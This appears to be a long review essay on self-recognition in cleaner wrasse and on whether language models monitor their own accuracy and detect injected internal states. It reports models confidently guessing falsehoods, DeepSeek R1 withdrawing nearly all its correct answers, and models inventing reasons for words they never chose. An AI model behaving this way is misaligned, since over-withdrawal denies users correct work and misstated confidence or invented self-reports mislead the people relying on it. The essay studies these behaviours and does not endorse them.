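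The simplest alternative explanation is that each fish had learned the face of a harmless companion. The experimenters tested this using the fact that a wrasse tolerates a neighbor that stays in its own territory but attacks one that disappears and then returns. After a day's absence, a photograph of a neighbor's face drew an average of 9.1 attacks, compared with 17.5 for a stranger's face and 1.5 for the fish's own. But these fish had lived with a mirror for months and with the neighbor for only a few days, so they might have tolerated their own face because it was much more familiar.

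In another experiment, eight fish with no marks of their own saw photographs of themselves with a brown spot on the throat. Six of them scraped their throats. None did so when the photograph had no spot, or when it showed a familiar fish with one. There were only 22 scrapes in total, of which one fish made 14 and three fish made one each. Still, an itch cannot explain the result, because nothing had been injected into these fish. Familiarity with the face cannot explain it either, unless they had also learned to connect that face with their own bodies.

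Such a connection would be a form of self-modeling. Kohda and colleagues suggest that a wrasse first uses movement matching to discover that the reflection is its own, then forms a lasting mental image of its face. They consider this evidence of private self-awareness, the awareness of one's own mental states. Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replies that nobody has observed a mental image in a fish, and that some unknown mechanism might produce the same behavior. He argues that even if the fish have such an image, it would be a tiny part of private self-awareness and would not show that they have access to their emotions, goals or thoughts. The photographs are good evidence that a wrasse can remember what it looks like, but not that it can reflect on its mind.

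### Knowing one's own size

Size decides most contests between wrasses, so a fish that knows how big it is can avoid fights it would lose. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (*Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, 2024) showed 15 wrasses photographs of strangers that were 10% larger than the subject, the same size, or 10% smaller. Eight of the fish then spent a week with a mirror and passed the mark test, while the other seven had no mirror. Afterward, all 15 saw new photographs. A partition kept the fish from looking at a photograph and the mirror at the same time.

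Before any of the fish had mirrors, the size of the photograph made no significant difference to how long the fish displayed at it. Afterward, the fish with mirrors displayed less at strangers their own size or larger than at smaller ones. The fish without mirrors remained aggressive throughout.

An analysis of all the data showed that aggression fell in the mirror group (*p* = 0.003), but not that the fall depended on the size of the photograph. Kobayashi and colleagues found an effect of size only when they analyzed the mirror group's second session alone (*p* = 0.0005). The fish might also have been comparing the strangers with a remembered companion that happened to be exactly their own size.

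Fish with mirrors often swam back to look at their reflection before returning to the photograph. Kobayashi and colleagues think they may have done this because they were uncertain about their size, which would hint at metacognition. But a fish should be least certain which is bigger when the stranger in the photograph is the same size, and these fish went back to the mirror most often when the stranger was larger. The threat of a larger opponent explains that pattern better than uncertainty does.

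In preliminary trials, wrasses without mirror experience attacked photographs 10% larger than themselves but not ones 20% larger. They apparently had a rough sense of their size already, perhaps from ordinary encounters with other fish, and the mirror may have made it more precise.

### A small brain and a wide range of skills

If the wrasse recognizes itself, mirror self-recognition does not require a large brain, but it may still require general capability. Experimenters have reported that wrasses deceive their clients, wait for better food, take account of what a partner can see, and use known rankings to work out which of two others ranks higher. A wrasse may serve clients over 2,000 times a day, and it needs to treat some clients better than others.

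Kohda and colleagues suggest that this practice may give wrasses advanced insights within a narrow part of their lives. If so, the fish is a good counterexample to the idea that self-recognition requires success across many different tasks. But nobody in these experiments tested wrasses on a broad range of tasks, so their general capability remains uncertain.

### Why an animal that recognizes itself might fail

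If the experimenters had used only blue and green marks, they would have wrongly concluded that the cleaner wrasse cannot recognize itself. Tests of other species could produce the same kind of false negative, because most experimenters have used marks with no meaning for the animal. An elephant that likes being dirty, for example, may see no reason to remove paint.

Other animals may not look closely enough. Gorillas generally avoid staring at one another's faces, and may avoid staring at their reflections too. Kohda and colleagues propose that Koko passed because she grew up among people and so never acquired this habit, but that would not explain Xebo's apparent success. Rhesus monkeys also avoid eye contact.

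A mirror is also a poor test for an animal that relies mainly on smell. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz therefore gave dogs an "olfactory mirror", a sample of their own urine to which she had added another odor. The dogs sniffed it longer than their unaltered urine or the added odor alone. Diana Reiss, who has tested dolphins and elephants with mirrors, told Quanta Magazine that she does not think this proves self-recognition. A dog might sniff longer because a familiar smell has changed, without identifying it as its own. The test also has no equivalent of reaching for a mark on one's own body.

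Even in species that have passed the mirror test, many individuals fail. Kohda's group puts the pass rate at about 40% in chimpanzees and magpies and 30% in gorillas and elephants, though the samples included only three elephants and five magpies. Kohda and colleagues think it irrational to conclude that one chimpanzee has a self-concept and its companion does not, since the companion may just be less curious.

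Low pass rates make small experiments unreliable. If 40% of the animals in a species that recognizes itself pass, the chance that every animal fails is 22% in a group of three and less than 1% in a group of ten. Low individual motivation could therefore explain a failure by three animals but not the near-total failure of the 51 wild baboons in the laser experiment. That result needs an explanation that applies to nearly all of the baboons, such as too little time with the mirror.

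### Could any failure count against self-awareness?

If researchers can always blame a failure on the mark, the mirror or the animal's mood, only successes will count as evidence, and the claim that self-awareness is widespread will be almost impossible to refute. Some arguments from Kohda's group come close to this. For instance, the group suggests that some animals that fail the mark test but use mirrors to find hidden objects, such as capuchins and grey parrots, have probably already recognized themselves.

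An experiment with marmosets counts against that suggestion. Experimenters took marmosets that could use a mirror to find hidden food and marked them with chocolate cream, which marmosets love. The marmosets tried to lick the chocolate off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues object that the marmosets had not been trained to eat chocolate off parts of their bodies they could see, but they accept that an animal may be able to use a mirror without recognizing itself, so evidence can change their view.

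They have been less clear about how quickly an animal should pass. By Gallup and Anderson's criteria, an animal new to mirrors should not pass at once. The 2022 paper reported that five of nine inexperienced wrasses scraped their throats within two hours, and acknowledged that people could use the result for or against self-recognition. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, then found that six of nine did so, and concluded that wrasses must be self-aware before they see a mirror. They argue that learning by association would take longer. But slower success would also have fitted the group's earlier view that fish come to recognize themselves over several days.

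Sogawa and colleagues did make a riskier prediction, that fish would stop attacking and testing the reflection before they first tried to remove the mark. All six fish did so. But they later made the kind of rapid movements that the group had previously interpreted as tests of the reflection and now interprets as exploration of how the mirror works. Under the old interpretation, the stages would have overlapped.

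Experimenters can make failures informative by deciding beforehand what would count as a failure. They could choose a mark that the animals reliably remove from body parts they can see, give them plenty of time with a mirror, and test enough of them that low motivation could not explain a complete failure. The baboon experiment used such a mark and enough animals, but gave them little time with the mirror.

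### Four hypotheses about how self-awareness evolved

How many failures are false negatives also affects which account of evolution is most plausible. Kohda and colleagues compare four.

| Hypothesis | Expected link with general capability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It arose once, in an ancestor of the great apes | A sharp divide between apes and all other animals | Repeated, well-controlled success in any other group |
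| It developed in gradual levels | A loose rise with capability, with many intermediate cases | Animals that reach a high level but lack the lower ones |
| It arose independently in several large-brained groups | A strong link with brain size and social complexity | Success in small-brained species, or failure in capable, social species on tests that suit them |
| An early ancestor of most vertebrates already had it | Little or no link, because nearly all vertebrates have it | Failure in many vertebrates, especially other fish, on tests that suit them |

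The wrasse results count most strongly against the hypothesis that self-modeling evolved only once, in great apes. Defenders of that hypothesis have to reject the results from wrasses and dolphins entirely.

De Waal's gradualism can accommodate the wrasse more easily. He compares self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer, and argues that every animal needs some self-concept, because even a monkey jumping to a branch has to know whether the branch will hold its weight. In 2019 he placed the wrasse at about the level of monkeys, below apes. The later photograph experiments make that ranking harder to maintain, because they suggest that a fish can do something most monkeys have not been shown to do. Kohda and colleagues add that gradualism gives no ecological reason why a few scattered species pass the mirror test while so many others fail. De Waal could answer that the mirror is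 only one test. He wants a larger set, including whether an animal can tell a cursor it controls from one that moves by itself, as macaques can. Gradualism would be easier to test if its defenders said which abilities belong to which layer.

The hypothesis of independent origins was first applied to great apes, elephants, dolphins and corvids, which all have large brains. Its supporters could add the wrasse if a complicated social life can substitute for a large brain. Orangutans live fairly solitary lives, so the cause in them would have to be the brain. An account that allows either cause fits more of the evidence but also rules out less. Ravens are still hard for it to explain, because they have both large brains and complicated social lives but have not passed the mirror test.

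Kohda and colleagues favor an early shared ancestor, a fish that lived before the ancestors of land vertebrates split from those of most modern fish. Sogawa and colleagues date the origin of self-awareness to at least 450 million years ago. In support, Kohda and colleagues point out that many fish recognize individuals by their faces, so part of the ability to recognize one's own face may be very old. But paper wasps also recognize faces, and an animal can recognize others without recognizing itself.

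This hypothesis depends heavily on how many of the failures are false negatives. If monkeys, parrots and most other animals really lack the ability, a shared origin would mean that many lineages lost it separately, and it would be simpler to suppose that a few gained it independently. If most of the failures are false negatives, a shared origin becomes much more plausible. Other fish would provide a good test. Jordan's group tried the mirror test on cichlids before turning to wrasses, and the cichlids did not pass. Cichlids also recognize one another's faces, so repeating the test with a mark that they reliably try to remove would help show whether the wrasse is typical of fish or an exception.

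## Do language models know when they are right?

Experimenters can give a language model uncertainty tests much like those they give monkeys, and can also ask it in words how sure it is. They can't give it the mirror test, because it has no face to mark. A language model is a neural network trained on text to assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To answer a question, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

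### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. For the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. An experimenter can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or let it skip the question, which resembles the opt-out response in animal experiments.

These measures can give different results. Token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts, because a model that is sure of the answer may still divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". They also depend on any reasoning the model writes before answering. Once it has written "so it must be Canberra", it will give "Canberra" a probability near 100%, even if it was unsure earlier. This is one reason Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*,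 asked models for a yes or no instead.

A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it can reflect how people write about confidence, or what training rewarded, rather than the probabilities behind the answer. As Moran and Whiting recount, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that it was systematically too high. Whether a model abstains also depends on what it has learned about the penalty for wrong answers. A model that assigns its answer a probability of 60% might state 90% confidence, and then answer rather than abstain because its training never penalized wrong answers.

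### From calibration to efficiency

Early results suggested that self-monitoring improves with scale. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When a large model gave an option a probability of 80%, that option was right close to 80% of the time. In the same study, models trained to predict whether they knew an answer did so fairly well on familiar kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on new ones.

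A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean used meta-*d*′ to measure that ability separately from skill at the task. They gave three models at least 10,000 sentences in each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. After each judgment, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

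The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' ratings reflected much, but not all, of the evidence behind their answers. The M-ratio did not simply rise with skill. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best of the three at telling speech from writing but had the lowest M-ratio on that task. GPT-5 was more than twice as sensitive as the others to a missing "the", and its M-ratio was also higher, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a meaningful difference. The usual raw measure of sensitivity, by contrast, correlated with skill at 0.9.

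Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models used their uncertainty to control their answers. When a prompt warned that one of the two answers was risky if wrong, a model should require more evidence before giving that answer. GPT-5 did so in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases. Three models are too few to establish whether this control improves with capability, and all three are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

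### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A larger comparison comes from Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, who gave 20 models 524 questions on learning, social reasoning, attention and other topics. On most of them, a model had to answer and then say whether it wanted to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether it would bet on being right. The main score was

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

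A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 40 percentage points. A model that withdraws all its answers or none of them scores zero. The table shows some results from the five tasks that used these questions.

| Model | Rank for accuracy | Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 |
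| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | 29.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 5.1 |

The correlation between accuracy and self-monitoring (Δ) was 0.16, close to zero, so Cacioli overstates the result in describing the two rankings as largely inverted. GPT-5.4 nano, for instance, did badly on both. With only 20 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive. An earlier experiment by Cacioli, using token probabilities, did find a complete inversion, but it included only four models, so there was a one in 24 chance of that happening at random.

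Comparing models within a family comes closer to testing the effect of scale alone, and it showed three different patterns. On the task designed to measure confidence, Δ rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family (17.1, 22.4 and 27.7), fell in Qwen (30.1, 21.8 and 11.2) and stayed nearly flat in Gemma (18.3, 18.3 and 16.7). The largest Qwen model was specialized for coding, so it differed from the others in more than size. The task had only 90 questions, so a model that gets 90% of them right makes nine errors, and withdrawing one more wrong answer raises its Δ by 11 points. These trends could easily change if Cacioli repeated the test.

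The score may also depend on how a model was trained to respond. A model trained to stand by its answers would keep the wrong ones even if it had some internal sign that they were doubtful. Four Gemini models kept nearly all their answers, which could reflect such training. But some errors were hard for almost every model to detect. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept all their answers and bet on them.

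The remaining task let models choose beforehand between answering directly, asking for a hint and declining. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was best at withdrawing its wrong answers, answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli takes this as a sign that judging an answer afterward is separate from regulating oneself in advance. Answering directly could also have been sensible, because a right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one. Under that rule, a model should ask for a hint only if its chance of being right without one is below about half. Sonnet got about nine in ten of these questions right, so it rarely had reason to ask.

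### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which usually makes them more accurate but may make them worse at judging their answers. The version of Qwen 80B trained for long reasoning ranked eight places higher for accuracy than the ordinary version. But it kept almost all its answers, right or wrong, and its Δ was only 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the ordinary version.

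By contrast, DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on each of four tasks, even though it had answered every question on them correctly. Cacioli suggests that long deliberation raises so many doubts that the model withdraws answers by default. DeepSeek V3.2, a related model without long reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers on the confidence task. R1 had no wrong answers to withdraw on those four tasks, so its results there show excessive caution, not an inability to recognize errors.

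Reasoning for longer before giving their confidence also helped reasoning models judge their accuracy, according to two 2025 papers that Moran and Whiting cite, one by Podolak and Verma and the other by Yoon and colleagues. A model can use that time to attempt the problem and see how the attempt goes. A person unsure whether she can solve an equation might do the same, but she would then be reporting the result of an attempt rather than a prior sense of her ability.

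### A model's own ability or the difficulty of the question

A model could look self-aware by judging how hard a question is for language models in general. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both get the 40 easy ones right and the 40 hard ones wrong, and each gets a different 10 of the remaining 20 right. Both are confident on the easy questions and unsure on the hard ones. Of the remaining 20, each is confident on 10 chosen at random and unsure on the rest. On average, each model will be right on 45 of its 50 confident answers and 5 of its 50 unsure ones.

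Accuracy of 90% when confident and 10% when unsure can look like excellent self-monitoring even when, as here, each model's confidence predicts the other's results just as well as its own. To find knowledge specific to one model, an experimenter has to look at questions where two models disagree and check whether the more confident one is more likely to be right.

Moran and Whiting tested 20 models on six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model whether it could answer each question before it tried. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely differences in confidence matched differences in success, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.037 for a set of factual questions and 0.025 for olympiad-level mathematics. These small correlations disappeared when they compared only models with similar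 overall accuracy.

They also checked what the scores would have been if each model's confidence had been just as informative but the models had not found the same questions hard. They shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its confidence and result on each question together. The pairwise scores were then well above the real ones on nearly every benchmark, which implies that most of the models' apparent self-knowledge was shared knowledge of difficulty.

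One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that did not fall when the models had similar accuracy. But the effect came almost entirely from pairing reasoning models with ordinary ones, and many of the reasoning models had worked on the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. The effect was not statistically significant between two reasoning models or between two ordinary ones.

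The models' confidence tracked even general difficulty only roughly. On the factual questions, the two correlated at 0.59. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions that nearly all the models agreed on, in results or in confidence, the correlation fell to 0.23. Some drop is expected, since removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty and weakens any correlation.

In a further test, they asked one model per benchmark, or two for the factual questions, to judge each question 20 times. They then compared each model's judgments with the average confidence of all the models. The group average predicted the individual model's success better in every case but one, which was nearly a tie. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgments ranked a question it got right above one it got wrong 62% of the time, while the group's did so 75% of the time.

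The models' reasoning nevertheless contained some information about their own mistakes. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical classifier on features of the question and of what the model wrote while judging it, such as the length of that text and how often words like "maybe" and "wait" appeared. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's repeated judgments did. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on data showing which answers were right, and the model got no such feedback. Still, the result suggests that a model can produce signs of its own uncertainty without using them when it states its confidence.

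Defenders of machine self-knowledge can object that a single yes or no discards much of what a model might report. Models also resemble one another, so there may be little individual ability to know about. On the factual questions, one factor accounted for about 68% of the variance in which questions the models got right. Moran and Whiting accept that a shared estimate of difficulty is a sensible guide in such cases. People use shared cues to difficulty too, but knowing how difficult a question is still does not amount to privileged access.

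### Training models to predict their accuracy

Language models may be poor at reporting their own ability because they haven't been trained to do it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, before answering and without written reasoning. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 when untrained models stated their confidence as a number, and 0.73 when the researchers read a prediction from the trained models' internal activity.

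The improvement was real, but the models had not always learned what their trainers intended. Yax and colleagues compared two properties of an answer. Its accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. Its consistency was how strongly the model favored any one option,

consistency = 1 − H / log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when it favors none of them. If a model gives a wrong option 97% and each of three others 1%, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. Such a model would give the same wrong answer almost every time.

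After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on medical topics outside the training correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, even on the many questions where it nearly always picked a wrong option. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions, which Yax and colleagues believe explains the difference. When they gave science or medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. Across all the tests, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as questions got farther from the training data.

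Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, because a model learns from its record that it does well at multiplication, as a teacher might learn this about a pupil. They compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state. That signal is available on any question, which would explain why models learned it early and could use it on new topics. The researchers could also read the signal halfway through the network, so it does not come only from the final layer, where the model's answer probabilities are almost explicit.

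Consistency could count as a form of self-modeling, since it gives a model information about its own state and can guide a decision to abstain. But an outside observer could measure it by asking the same question many times, so the model's advantage may only be that it doesn't need to repeat the question. Consistency might also reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Comparing the ten models with one another, as Moran and Whiting did with theirs, would show how much of the signal was specific to each.

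The trained versions could also no longer answer questions, so each one predicted the behavior of the model it came from rather than its own. Larger models might behave differently, but there is reason to expect any model to have trouble with firmly held errors, because it may not be able to distinguish a falsehood from a truth it has learned equally thoroughly. People may have the same limitation, since Caziot and Mamassian found in 2021 that human confidence in perceptual judgments follows consistency more closely than accuracy.

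### Guessing rates and general scores

The strongest recent models differ greatly in how often they answer when they should decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from fields such as business, law and health. The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

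Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions answered correctly. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% incorrectly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Models with similar general scores can have quite different hallucination rates. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. When the model came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index and had a hallucination rate of 51%. On the version of the factual test then in use, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which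 implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. The index includes the factual test, so the two scores are not fully independent. In the June 2026 version, avoiding hallucinations had 4% of the weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Low rates don't necessarily indicate self-knowledge either, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question, including ones it could have answered. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

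The main difficulty is that the rate depends on a model's policy as well as its self-knowledge. Suppose two models are each certain of 60 answers out of 100, can identify exactly which 60 those are, and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
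| Answer only when certain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 60 |

An ordinary benchmark counts only right answers, so the model that always answers wins 70 to 60. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models confidently state falsehoods, because it gives developers an incentive to train models to guess. Moran and Whiting make the same argument about training that rewards only correct final answers.

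Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold, *t*, above which a model should answer. A right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining would earn nothing. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75%. Stating the threshold would also make benchmarks better tests of self-monitoring, because a model would need to change how often it declines as the threshold changed.

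In the net score used by Artificial Analysis, a wrong answer cancels a right one, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that followed this rule perfectly would still have a substantial hallucination rate. If it had a 60% chance of being right on each of 20 questions, it should answer them all, and the eight it could expect to get wrong would all count toward the rate. The rate also includes errors made with high confidence, which are not guesses in the usual sense.

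Rapid changes within one company's models suggest that policy matters a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, even though it had the best net score of the 40 models in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. About a year later, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. The questions had changed somewhat, but training the model to decline probably caused at least part of such a large fall.

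Declining more often is better evidence of self-monitoring when accuracy doesn't fall. Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 92% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 51%, with no loss of accuracy. If Astra had started declining at random, it would have lost many right answers, but it might also have learned enough new facts to make up for them. To tell these explanations apart, testers could ask each model all the questions again without the option to decline. A model that monitors itself well should do much worse on the questions it had declined than on those it had answered.

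## Can language models detect changes to their own internal states?

Experimenters can check a model's confidence against whether its answers are correct, but they usually don't know what state the model was in, so they can't check a claim like "I was thinking about the sea" in the same way. Models have also learned from many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so they can talk convincingly about their own without examining their internal states. Concept injection avoids this problem by putting a known state into the model and asking the model about it.

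### How concept injection works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer modifies. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected concepts into nine Claude models made by Anthropic, the company where he works. For a word such as "bread", the procedure is:

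1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder, *v*, is a pattern specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, add the pattern to its activations at the same layer: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength of the injection.
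5. Have another language model judge the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.
6. Repeat the conversation without an injection to count false alarms.

The order matters in step 5 because a model can learn about an injection by reading its own words. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something was odd.

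The model usually fails to detect an injection that is too weak, and when the injection is too strong, the concept dominates its response. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the nine models raised a false alarm in 100 trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Random patterns worked much less well, leading Opus 4.1 to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

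Lindsey also considered that injecting the concept of bread might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought would be an easy way to bring it up. He therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still detected 18% of injections.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

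1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state, so a different state would lead to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
3. **Internality.** The state influences the description from inside, without passing through the model's own output. A model that sees it has written about bread for three paragraphs, and concludes that bread is on its mind, fails this criterion.
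4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. If an injection makes "love" the likeliest next word, a model that has written "I am thinking about" may finish the sentence with "love" without having recognized anything.

Injection experiments test the first three criteria fairly directly, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. The pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely. The model seems to need a further step to get from the pattern to "yes", and most of the later disputes are about what that step is.

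### Remembering an intention and controlling a thought

Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations for the earlier sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect.

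This suggests that the model judges what it meant partly from its earlier activations, not only by rereading the conversation. This experiment worked best at a layer a little over halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He asked them to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word. The match was closer when he told them to think about the word, but it was usually above the baseline even when he told them not to. All nine models showed a difference between the two instructions, and it was typically larger in the less capable ones. Lindsey notes that this kind of control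 may not require introspection. A model may simply carry the word forward from the instruction.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, which have 235 billion and 405 billion parameters (values learned in training). Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Llama's best rates were 32% and 13%.

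The wrong guesses had little to do with what the experimenters had injected. Three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When the models do name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them likely to talk about it.

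In a further experiment, Lederman and Mahowald wrote the concept's name into the model's side of the conversation before asking the question. At one layer, this raised how often Qwen named the concept correctly from 6% to 24%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. They compare the models to people in Nisbett and Wilson's account of introspection, who notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

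Another experiment suggests that some information about the concept does survive. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The model could use only the traces left in its stored activations from the earlier text. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information. The researchers read the model's choices from one of its later layers and recovered up to 1.66 bits. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the stored traces may have made the model more likely to choose some concepts without recognizing them as injected.

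A model can also name an injected thought more often when it is asked about injected thoughts than when it is not. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process both images and text. When they showed Gemma-3-27B a blank image and asked about injected thoughts, it detected the injection and gave the exact word in 31% of trials. When they used the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the word in only 3%.

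However, the model often confused thoughts with images. Stronger injections led it to report the concept as an object in the blank image. When the image showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell from 35% to 3% on a slightly more lenient measure. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures. When shown an apple, for instance, it claimed that someone had injected "temptation".

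### What a "yes" refers to

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a bias. If *x* is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

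Suppose an injection adds 5 to the log-odds of "yes" for every question. If the log-odds start at −10 for "Is the Moon made of green cheese?", the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, so the answer is still almost always "no". If they start at −3 for "Do you detect an injected thought?", the probability rises from 5% to 88%. The model would seem to detect injections even though the injection raised the log-odds of "yes" equally for both questions.

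In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found such a bias in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift toward "yes" was almost identical for the question about injected thoughts and for factual questions (*r* = 0.999). They suggest that larger models may not have this problem. Determining whether Lindsey's Claude models have it would require comparing the underlying scores, but outsiders do not have access to those models' activations.

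A bias toward answering "yes" can also be specific to strange questions about minds. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into a *different* model. When they injected a concept into Qwen, at many layers it said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At one of the better layers, in 29% of trials, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to have an injected thought more often than that, so bias did not explain all of those claims.

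Hahami and colleagues inject a concept into the activations for one of several numbered sentences and ask the model which sentence they changed, so a bias toward answering "yes" cannot raise its score. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with ten positions and a "none" option. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy fell below chance when random patterns of the same size were injected instead, so they were not merely reacting to the size of the disturbance. The 44% to 66% rates are inflated, because the test used only concepts on which the models had done well in earlier trials.

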